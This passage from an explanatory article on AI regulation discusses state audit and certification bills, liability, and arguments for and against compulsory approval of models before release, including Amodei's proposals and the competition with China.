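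Illinois has added an audit law, SB 315. Audits can reveal that a company ignores its own safety plan, but a company with a weak plan may pass. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, allowed private bodies chosen by the state to certify models, and gave developers of certified models a defence in some injury lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither text required models to be certified before release. The defence in SB 813 would have weakened liability in a situation where Shavell's theory suggests combining liability with regulation. Amodei's proposal would leave companies liable even when they follow the safety rules.

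Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### The case against compulsory approval

Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". One objection is that nobody can write the criteria. OpenAI, for example, plans to base its levels of ability partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A regulator with vague criteria might approve whatever a persuasive company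 submits, or refuse a useful model out of caution. Both risks are reasons to begin with a few dangers that experts can test for, such as help with cyberattacks, and to leave general judgements of "safety" until there is a way to measure it.

Opponents also expect the largest companies to benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that firms with "armies of lawyers" will write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an openly hostile account. He adds that Amodei says nothing about how to keep the officials trustworthy. The cost to small firms depends on which developers the law covers. California's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up is exempt from them until its revenue passes that threshold. The objection is stronger against a standards body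 run by the three leading companies than against a public regulator.

The most influential objection in Washington is that strict rules would let China catch up, and Trump has used it to argue for lighter ones. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A review before release need not shorten that lead, because the developer can work on the next model while it waits. A 90-day ban on using a new model for research might shorten it. If the ban delayed each generation by three months and Chinese developers kept their pace, a 12-month lead would be gone after four generations. Amodei proposes protecting the lead by blocking exports of advanced chips to China and Chinese access to data centres abroad. His plan therefore depends on controls that work outside the United States, and on a lead long enough to absorb delays for safety.
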